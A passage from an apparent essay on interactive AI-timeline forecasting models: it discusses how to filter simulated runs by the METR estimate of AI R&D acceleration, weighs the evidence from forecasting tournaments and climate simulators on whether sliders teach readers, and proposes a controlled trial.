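| 2 | 3 | 4.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.0 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.4 | 42 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.8 | 32 |

The median wait is 21 months. If a survey in January finds an uplift between 3.5 and 5.5, only three settings match, with waits of 13, 16 and 32 months, so the median falls to 16 months. The setting with the earliest date doesn't match, because it predicted an uplift of 7.3.

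Then the forecaster learns that the uplift in August was about 3. This rules out the 13-month setting and leaves the 16- and 32-month settings, with a midpoint of 24. The forecast moves later even though 3 was the highest of the original guesses. Uplift started from a higher level and still ended up in the same range, so it must have grown more slowly.

A reader with sliders might start from an August uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, which predict 3.0 for January, and look for a way to get 4.2. Either shortening the doubling time to 3 months or raising the August uplift to 2.6 works equally well, but the first gives AC in 13 months and the second in 18. Someone who moves one slider until the output fits will probably miss the other answer. The AI Futures Project's forecasters worked by hand in this way in their April update, when they shortened their doubling times after new time-horizon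 data came in. A filter keeps every combination that fits, and also links inputs that used to be independent. In the example, it keeps a three-month doubling time only with an August uplift of 2.

### METR's estimate

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he was eager for real-world data on how much AI speeds up research before automating it fully. Eleven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided data that can be compared with the AI Futures Model.

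METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's overall estimate was about 2, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

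The share of this acceleration that comes from AI is even less certain. METR guessed about 80%. Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues estimated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra part is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives a factor of roughly 1.7.

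A factor of 1.7 for all AI progress is much more than a factor of 1.7 for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the difference for a doubling of progress. AI researchers improve only the software part of effective compute. For effective compute to grow twice as fast without faster growth in training computation, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. This corresponds to software normally supplying between half and two thirds of progress. If research depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments,

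research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

so labor has to increase by the square of the speedup in software. Allowing for some uncertainty about the speedup, Cotra used 2 to 3 for software, which gives 4 to 9 for labor. Ideas also get harder to find as progress accelerates, so the figure today might be closer to 10.

The same formulas may explain why the result surprised the AI Futures Project. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, coding uplift would have reached about 2.5 by November. Even if AI had sped up all research labor that much, not just coding, software would have improved about 1.6 times as fast and AI progress as a whole only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

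### The November filter

The August version of the model put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 in November 2026 below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive of the three forecasters'. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched a speedup of 1.7, without changing the equations or input ranges. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in those runs was February 2027.

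They then added a second condition, a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, and the forecast moved later, as in the nine-setting example. Most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May, so the second condition removed many of the fastest-growing runs.

The group also tried several simpler calculations.

| Method | Date of SAR |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
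| The same, also filtered for 1.2 in May | later |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software-driven explosion | during 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labor uplift | mid-2028 |

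The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. It includes the speedup from further automation, which at least three of the simpler methods leave out. Its surviving runs also start from a higher level of research taste. In the median run, AI in September 2026 was already as good as a median researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. A reader who thinks AI was still well short of that has a reason to expect SAR later than February.

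The forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts have changed a lot in three months. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for AC, an easier milestone than SAR, of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). They also thought then that progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They now estimate that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

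Other people who follow AI closely changed their minds less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and asked why forecasters were so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. Mowshowitz had expected a speedup of this kind already. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for a new model. Ryan Greenblatt, however, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

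In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected most to the forecast for TED-AI. METR measured progress toward automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually think the delay will come after AI research is automated, for example because AI companies lack data from other fields. METR's report has no evidence about that delay, so filtering the model's runs for 1.7 leaves the disagreement unchanged. The filtered runs still go quickly from SAR to TED-AI because the equations assume that SAR leads to TED-AI.

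### What the model got wrong

When an observation lands in the far tail of a forecast, the forecaster may have been unlucky, or may have chosen bad ranges or bad equations. A filter handles bad luck and bad ranges fairly well, but it can't fix the equations. A wrong model can match an observation for the wrong reason and then carry that error into its extrapolations.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the inputs and the equations. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates is that the model may have underestimated how much AI just short of AC helps with coding.

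*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) sorts the possibilities using a three-stage loop through which AI improves itself. Higher ECI scores bring more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort raises the scores again. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up more than expected must think that at least one stage is stronger than they thought. Davidson mostly updated toward a stronger link from scores to labor. A twofold speedup rules out the view that a shortage of computing power was already severely limiting the link from labor to total effort, but it could still do so later. Someone who doubts that AI is behind the acceleration should instead conclude that a given amount of research effort produces more progress than expected.

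A filter divides credit between the stages according to the ranges the forecasters entered. If they gave the first stage a wide range and the third a narrow one, most runs that pass the filter will have an unusually strong first stage, regardless of what happened at Anthropic.

The filter also can't account for a cause that the model leaves out. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli noticed that METR hadn't ruled out faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model of AI research, twice the usual experiment compute makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. Tadepalli expects experiments and AI labor to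 have contributed about equally. If the total speedup is 1.9, each accounts for a factor of about 1.4, so the filter should use 1.4 instead of 1.9.

The AI Futures Model can't easily represent this explanation, because its simulated company never shifts computing power from training to experiments. It has to reach 1.7 another way, such as through better research taste, which also makes SAR arrive sooner.

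### How much 1.7 can support

Few runs pass a filter this strict. If Kokotajlo's distribution consisted of 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would have a speedup of 1.7 or more. The median of 400 runs is reasonably stable, with a 95% interval from about the 45th to the 55th percentile of the filtered distribution. If a second condition removes nine tenths of those runs, the interval for the median of the remaining 40 widens to about the 34th to the 66th percentile.

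More runs would fix this, but they wouldn't make the tail more trustworthy. A forecaster who enters a median and a range for an input has usually thought about ordinary values, and the program fills in the extremes with a standard curve. After a surprise, the forecast depends almost entirely on those extremes and on which of them occur together.

The target is uncertain as well, and a method from engineering shows how much this matters. Engineers who model oil reservoirs have long adjusted their models to fit a field's past production, which they call history matching. Statisticians later developed a more cautious version, which climate scientists and astronomers also use. It rules out settings that can't be right and doesn't look for the best one. For each setting, they calculate an "implausibility":

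I(θ) = |y − f(θ)| / √(V_obs + V_model)

f(θ) is the model's result for the setting, V_obs is the variance of the error in the observation, and V_model is the variance of the error they expect from the model even with the right inputs. They usually discard a setting if I is above 3, then draw new settings from the region that remains and repeat the process with more observations. If no setting survives, the equations are wrong, or the allowances for error were too small.

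METR's range of 1.3 to 3 suggests a standard deviation of at least 0.4 for the observation. Combining this with 0.2 for the model gives a denominator of about 0.45. A run in which AI doesn't speed up progress has a result of 1.0, so its implausibility is 0.7/0.45, or about 1.6. By this standard, METR's estimate doesn't rule out any run as too slow.

Weighting the runs is a compromise between this and a strict filter. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a run with a speedup of 1.2 gets a little over half the weight of one at exactly 1.7. More than 96% of Kokotajlo's August runs were below 1.7, so runs with modest speedups would probably still dominate the forecast, and SAR would come well after February 2027. The strict filter therefore estimates when SAR arrives only on the condition that the speedup is 1.7 and the model is otherwise right.

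Other evidence could justify more confidence in a high figure. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. That increase implies that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive by the second quarter of 2026, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good and as concise as before. In informal polls, the company's staff put their own speedup at 12 in October.

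Evidence from other companies points the other way. In the survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 for labor and 1.10 to 1.12 for AI progress as a whole. These figures probably understate AI's full effect, since the researchers compared frontier AI with an older model, not with no AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at an 80% success rate with data on real work inside two companies. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

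A filter that used all these observations would depend less on METR's graph. Its designer would also have to judge how far one company's experience applies to another, because the model simulates only the leading company.

### Checks a page could build in

A playground could filter quickly by doing all the simulation runs in advance, saving their settings and results, and searching them whenever a reader enters an observation. At one second per run, 100,000 runs would take about 28 hours on a single processor. After that, a reader could change the observation from 1.7 to 1.4 and almost immediately see the new spread of dates and the number of runs it is based on. The page could warn readers when that number gets small.

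An even simpler addition would be to print the current speedup of AI progress that the settings imply, next to the forecast date and the latest measurement. The page would have to label the number carefully, because by Cotra's calculation a doubling of overall progress and a ninefold speedup of researchers can describe the same thing.

Some implied numbers are easier to judge when restated as choices. Tadepalli found that a sevenfold speedup of researchers is enough to explain most of METR's result. A speedup that large would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier AI. Most people can't tell whether seven is the right number, but an Anthropic researcher can say whether that trade sounds sensible.

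Past data is harder to use as a test, because a modeler can always add parameters until a curve fits it. To address this in a study of whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI fitted several curves to part of the data and checked how well each one predicted the rest. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and a model with two separate straight lines predicted those three best. A playground could do the same by leaving the most recent year of data out of the fit and then plotting it over the forecast.

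Pages can also move linked inputs together. On takeoffspeeds.com, a simple rule that reproduces the gaps Davidson paired with training requirements of 1e36 and 1e33 is

log10(gap) = 4 + (log10(requirement) − 36) / 3

When a reader lowers the requirement, the page could move the gap slider by this rule and explain why. The reader should still be able to move it back, since the link between the two settings is one person's judgment. The rule also fails at higher values. For a requirement of 1e39, it gives a gap of 1e5, but Davidson chose 1e6.

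A page could discourage tuning by recording the inputs before it shows any output, much as the forecasters tried to do in August. The reader would set the main sliders and press a button, and the page would save the values with the date before drawing the graph. Readers could change their answers afterwards, but the first would stay on record. The page should record filter settings in the same way, because a person who chooses the observation, the tolerance and whether to include the figure for May has at least three ways to move the predicted date.

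Saved settings become more useful over time. The AI Futures Model site can already store a reader's inputs in a link, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) used such a link for a calculation based on its score for the AI 2027 scenario. The paper found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace by the end of 2025. Later data raised this figure to 75%.

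Even when a forecast is scored honestly, the result depends on the method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On time horizons, AI was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the original model but 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error. A page that saves forecasts should therefore save the scoring rule with them.

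A standard rule scores a probability forecast by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the speedup in November was at least 1.7, someone who gave that a 20% chance in August scores higher than someone who gave it 4%, by the logarithm of five. One result can easily be luck, but after twenty or thirty it would be fairly clear whose settings deserved attention. The filtered model's median date for SAR, February 2027, will be among the first forecasts that can be checked.

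## Evidence on whether people learn from interactive models

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of an AI forecasting playground. The nearest evidence comes from forecasters who describe how their own models changed their minds, and from experiments on other interactive tools, mainly a forecasting platform and two climate simulators. Few of these experiments tested whether people can tell which input a result depends on, the question that matters most for a playground.

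### Forecasters who deferred to their models

In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo noticed that the new AI Futures Model conflicted with his intuitions about where AI was heading. He decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and moved his forecasts later, "mostly just going with what the model says". He still gave some weight to his feeling that the Automated Coder (AC) was at most five years away, because his intuitions about AI had been good over the previous decade.

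Eli Lifland's record is more detailed. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published the history of his median date for AGI, with his reasons for each change.

| When | Median for AGI | Lifland's reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly the company of people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the first timelines model, and higher benchmark scores than he had expected |
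| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model's dates for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Interim results from the AI Futures Model |

Models contributed to each of the last four changes, which together took him back to where he had started. The July corrections also mean that some of what he learned from the first model was wrong. He may have understood the question much better by the end, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

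Deferring to the model doesn't seem to have clearly helped Kokotajlo either. In the same December post, he wrote that his intuition was roughly the *AI 2027* story, but taking a year or two longer. After the model's miss in November 2026, that intuition looks better than the forecast he adopted instead.

People also find it hard to say why they changed their minds. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, which he attributed mostly to an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the first model. But he said he probably found the argument convincing because recent events, such as a slowdown in the main stage of AI training, had already shaped his intuitions.

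The AI Futures Project says quantitative models also help it decide which arguments deserve the most attention, a benefit that has little to do with dates. Kokotajlo, for example, came to think that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values. That is useful to know, but he learned it as one of the model's developers, who have to choose every equation and defend every input, whereas a visitor can just move two sliders. Forecasters who learned nothing from a model also have less reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make models look more instructive than they are.

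### Adjustable settings in a forecasting tournament

The closest thing to a randomized trial of sliders was part of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports on 547 people who forecast the answers to 398 questions over eight months of 2019. One question was about the price of gasoline in Nairobi that November. The organizers paid participants $20 a week for making at least five forecasts and gave prizes for accuracy.

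The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the website. The first showed charts of past data, and the second added a statistical model's forecast. The third also let people choose a different model, change how much past data it used, or set the average and spread of the forecast themselves. The researchers included these controls because earlier experiments had found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it.

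They scored accuracy by the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, then rescaled the scores so that hard and easy questions counted equally. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 1 is one standard deviation.

| Version of the site | People | Mean score | Median score | 25th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
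| Past data and model forecasts | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| The same, with adjustable settings | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

People with adjustable settings had the best mean score of the three groups, but their advantage must have come from questions where they had nothing to adjust. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions, and this group did not do well on questions with charts. Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. A separate group of 538 people, who used a different website with no charts or models, had a better mean score than any of the three.

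The participants used the adjustable settings "very rarely", even though the organizers paid them to forecast and rewarded accuracy. The trial is therefore good evidence that offering controls doesn't help much, but what happens when people use them is only weakly tested.

Training worked better. Some participants spent about half an hour on a cartoon course that explained how each model worked and how to avoid trusting it too much or too little, while others read popular articles about forecasting. Afterwards, the trained group was more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. This suggests that adding a short lesson to a playground might help readers more than adding another slider.

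### Climate simulators in a group

Climate researchers have studied interactive models for much longer than AI forecasters have. The climate models C-ROADS and En-ROADS are free web tools that recalculate almost immediately. C-ROADS lets people enter future emissions for countries or groups of countries and see the projected warming by 2100. En-ROADS has almost 30 controls for policies and trends, such as a carbon price or population growth.

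*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports on 39 sessions of a role-playing game with 2,042 participants. Players represented countries at United Nations climate talks, negotiated for up to three hours, and entered their pledges into the C-ROADS simulation. The researchers surveyed players before and after the game, and 42% gave usable answers.

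The surveys tested understanding as well as motivation, including a question about how carbon dioxide accumulates. The amount in the air keeps rising as long as emissions exceed what plants and oceans absorb, just as a bathtub fills while more water comes in than drains out. Even highly educated adults often get this wrong. The share of correct answers to this question rose from 33% to 50%, and the share of people who knew that humans are the main cause of climate change rose from 74% to 85%.

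Feelings of urgency and intentions to act also increased. Participants who became more worried or more hopeful tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge had no significant link with willingness. A study that measures only motivation therefore can't show whether a simulator improves understanding.

The role-play study had no control group, so the effect of the simulator can't be separated from the effects of the rest of the session. Between rounds, a facilitator explained the bathtub comparison, which may have been enough to improve the answers without any software. Taking the same survey twice may also have improved them. Several of the researchers had helped build C-ROADS.

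In many sessions, the players' first pledges made emissions peak and then fall slightly. The players expected carbon dioxide in the air to fall too, and asked why it kept rising on the screen. A playground could surprise readers in the same way, for example when a reader narrows the gap on takeoffspeeds.com and sees AGI arrive later.

About 160 of the American players opposed government regulation of markets, which gave them an unwelcome conclusion to accept. In this group, correct answers to the bathtub question rose from 31% to 53%, and the share who blamed humans for climate change rose from 65% to 83%. The second increase suggests that these players did not use C-ROADS only to confirm what they already thought.

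Later research has used En-ROADS. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a similar role-play taught people which climate solutions have the most leverage, which is close to asking which slider matters. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), an announcement from the group behind the simulators, reports that the sample included more than 1,200 people, that participants learned about high-impact solutions, and that many took action in the following months because of the experience. That last claim relies on participants' own judgments, and people are not very reliable about what caused their own behavior.

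*Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) again compared surveys from before and after the simulation. According to Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026), almost 1,000 people, including members of Congress, mayors and senior executives, took part in 37 sessions, and their knowledge of effective solutions improved. These are the kind of people AI forecasters would most like to reach, so it matters that they were willing to try a simulator.

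One En-ROADS study does have a comparison group. *The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* analyzes almost 1.7 million tweets by 140 policymakers who had used the simulator and 447 who had not. But tweets show what politicians choose to talk about rather than what they understand. The politicians who used the simulator may also have already cared more about climate.

### Eight minutes alone with En-ROADS

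Most visitors to an AI playground use it alone, with no facilitator or assigned role. *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection* (Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler, 2024) tested En-ROADS under those conditions in a randomized experiment with 249 students at a German distance-learning university. Three groups had eight minutes to find settings that would limit warming to 1.5°C. One explored freely, one also received information about the settings, and one followed step-by-step advice. A control group spent the eight minutes studying a screenshot of the default settings and another of a solution.

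Using the simulator changed how much influence people thought various factors had on the climate. Compared with the control group, users rated carbon pricing, new zero-carbon technology and changes in population or economic growth as more influential, and renewable energy subsidies, fossil fuel taxes and energy efficiency as less influential. Seven of the nine ratings differed between the groups. None of the seven differences would pass the strictest common correction for nine comparisons, but chance alone would rarely produce so many.

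The experiment found no significant effect on beliefs about the impact of climate change or the urgency of acting, on emotional concern or motivation, or on how people judged nine real political proposals. The sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones.

The biggest effect by far was on confidence. Users agreed much more strongly that tools like En-ROADS helped them distinguish effective climate policies from ineffective ones, especially if they had some information about the settings while exploring. The researchers did not score whether users had become better at making that distinction, and users' judgments of the real proposals were about the same as everyone else's. An AI playground could easily have the same effect, making readers feel that they understand a forecast when they have only seen it change.

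Some users may have learned to overestimate carbon dioxide removal. When asked which factor would have the most influence by the end of the century, people who had used the simulator chose carbon dioxide removal more often than the control group did. Landmann and colleagues point out that current technology can remove only small amounts and uses a lot of energy. They suggest that users were frustrated that each measure made little difference and hoped for another solution.

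### Readers who don't touch the controls

People can learn from a simulator only if they use it. Gregor Aisch, a former graphics editor at The New York Times, wrote in 2017 that only about 10% to 15% of visitors to an interactive page clicked on its buttons. The share is probably higher for playgrounds, since people usually visit them to try them, but many visitors may still see only the default forecast.

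Landmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhao and colleagues of interactive graphics for teaching statistics. Many students studied the graphic carefully but didn't change anything unless someone guided them. Students generally preferred the interactive versions, but these had no general advantage for learning, so a playground's popularity is poor evidence that it helps people learn.

Asking for a prediction first is one way to get readers involved. In controlled experiments run by Yea-Seul Kim, Katharina Reinecke and Jessica Hullman in 2017, people who predicted data before seeing it, or explained it to themselves, remembered and understood it better than a control group. This is consistent with the C-ROADS sessions, where a wrong expectation led players to ask a question. A playground could have readers predict how far the date will move if they double a parameter before they can move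 the slider. However, a wrong guess about a playground's output teaches readers only about the model. The people in the experiments were predicting data that had already been collected, so their wrong guesses could teach them something about the world.

In 2019 Pierre Dragicevic and colleagues presented "explorable multiverse analyses", in which readers of a scientific paper can switch between ways of analyzing the same data and see how the results change. The idea builds on the multiverse approach to statistics, where researchers report the results of many reasonable analyses instead of choosing one. Dragicevic and colleagues built five examples and described the range of possible designs, but did not test whether readers learned more from them.

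The full set of results is the feature most worth copying, because a reader who can only switch between analyses may stop at the one they like best. Seeing all the results together would show them how unusual that analysis is. In the nine-setting example for the coding-uplift calculator, the wait for AC ranges from 10 to 52 months, and only one setting gives a wait longer than 42 months. Displaying all nine waits next to the reader's choice would make it obvious when they had picked the longest.

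### What carries over to AI forecasts

Most of the controls in the climate simulators C-ROADS and En-ROADS represent decisions, such as how quickly a country cuts its emissions. Players are told to reach a target, so they are supposed to keep adjusting the controls until warming is low enough. Most sliders on an AI playground instead represent beliefs about facts, so adjusting them to reach a chosen date is tuning. Studies of the climate simulators therefore provide almost no evidence about tuning, even if their findings about learning are right.

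They also rely on physics that almost all experts accept, so players who come to understand the bathtub analogy have learned something true about the atmosphere. For AI, there is no known date to compare answers with, and the models may be wrong. A reader who perfectly understood the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model would have been as surprised by METR's report as the model's developers were.

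Researchers can still test whether people understand a model without knowing whether the model is right. They can ask which input accounts for the gap between two forecasts, or how far the date moves if one input changes, and check the answers by computer. The C-ROADS results make it plausible that people would get better at such questions, at least with help, and the results of Landmann and colleagues suggest that even eight minutes alone can change which factors people consider important. But the tournament suggests that people may not change the settings.

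### A trial that could settle the matter

A good trial would use an imaginary technology, so that the experimenters know the right answers. Every participant would read the same short file of surveys and studies about, say, a new machine that helps builders work faster. The experimenters would generate the data in the file from chosen values of the calculator's three inputs and add noise, so that some of the evidence conflicts. They would then randomly assign participants to four groups.

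| Group | What participants do |
| --- | --- |
| Article | Read the default forecast and a table of what happens when each input changes |
| Open playground | Move sliders and see the date change immediately |
| Hidden date | Set the same sliders, but see the date only after submitting them |
| Prediction first | Guess how far each change will move the date before seeing the result |

The article group is essential because the other groups may learn only what they could have learned from a table. Each group should have the same amount of time.

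To measure understanding, the experimenters would take the page away, describe pairs of forecasters who disagree, and ask participants which input explains most of the gap between each pair's forecasts. They would need to choose the pairs carefully, because sometimes no single input explains most of the gap. For example, the two imaginary users of the coding-uplift calculator disagreed about both today's uplift and the doubling time, and got dates about 56 months apart. Starting from the earlier date, changing only the uplift accounts for 14 of those months and changing only the doubling time accounts for 17. The other 25 appear only when both change.

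In a better pair, both forecasters would have a doubling time of 5 months, but one would have uplifts of 2 today and 20 at AC, and the other 1.2 and 32. The gap would then be 15 months, with today's uplift accounting for almost 12 of them whichever uplift is changed first. Some pairs should also be far from the default settings, to test whether people understood the model or just remembered which slider had moved the date most.

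Tuning is harder to measure. The obvious method is to ask for an expected date at the start and check whether the final settings reproduce it. But a reader who gets a strange result, looks at the evidence again and finds a real mistake would then count as biased. To avoid this, the experimenters could tell a random half of each group that they will have to defend an early date in a debate afterwards, and the rest a late one. Both halves have the same evidence, so honest corrections should bring their answers closer together. The measure would be

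tuning factor = (W_late / W_early with the date visible) / (W_late / W_early with the date hidden)

W is the geometric mean of the waits that participants' settings produce, which keeps a few extreme answers from dominating. Suppose people defending a late date choose settings that produce waits 10% longer than the other side's when the date is hidden, and 30% longer when they can see it. The tuning factor is 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18, so seeing the date has increased the ratio between the two sides' waits by about 18%. The original 10% is ordinary bias in reading the evidence, which the playground didn't cause. A factor of 1 would mean that seeing the date made no difference.

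The trial should also test whether people trust a model too much. The experimenters could plant an error in the equations for some of the open group, chosen at random, such as the interpolation bug from the first *AI 2027* model. They would ask everyone for their own expected date before and after using the model. If people move as far toward the faulty model's forecast as toward the sound one's, they are deferring to the model, even if they have learned about its sliders. The experimenters would have to tell participants about the error at the end.

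The sample would be large but affordable. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 33% to 50%, as in the C-ROADS study, requires about 130 people per group. Testing the tuning factor requires more because it involves comparing four sets of people. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the experimenters would want about 350 people on each side of the debate in both the open and hidden-date groups, or 1,400 in total. Adding 150 people in each of the other two groups brings the trial to about 1,700, roughly three times as many as used the three experimental websites in the tournament. Testing the planted error thoroughly would take more people.

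Being assigned a side in a debate is a weak substitute for holding a belief for years. A second round should therefore use the real AI calculator, recruit professional forecasters and policy staff as well as students, and record each person's own expected date beforehand. Those with the most at stake could then compare the settings they choose when the date is visible with those they choose when it is hidden. They could also forecast the results of next year's survey of coding uplift, and these forecasts could be scored long before anyone knows when AGI arrived.

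The experimenters should compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who never move a slider. People who explore a lot are probably more curious and better with numbers, so comparing them with everyone else would mistake abilities they already had for effects of the playground. If most of the open group leaves the defaults alone even in a paid experiment, and the group doesn't learn, that result would be evidence about playgrounds as people really use them.
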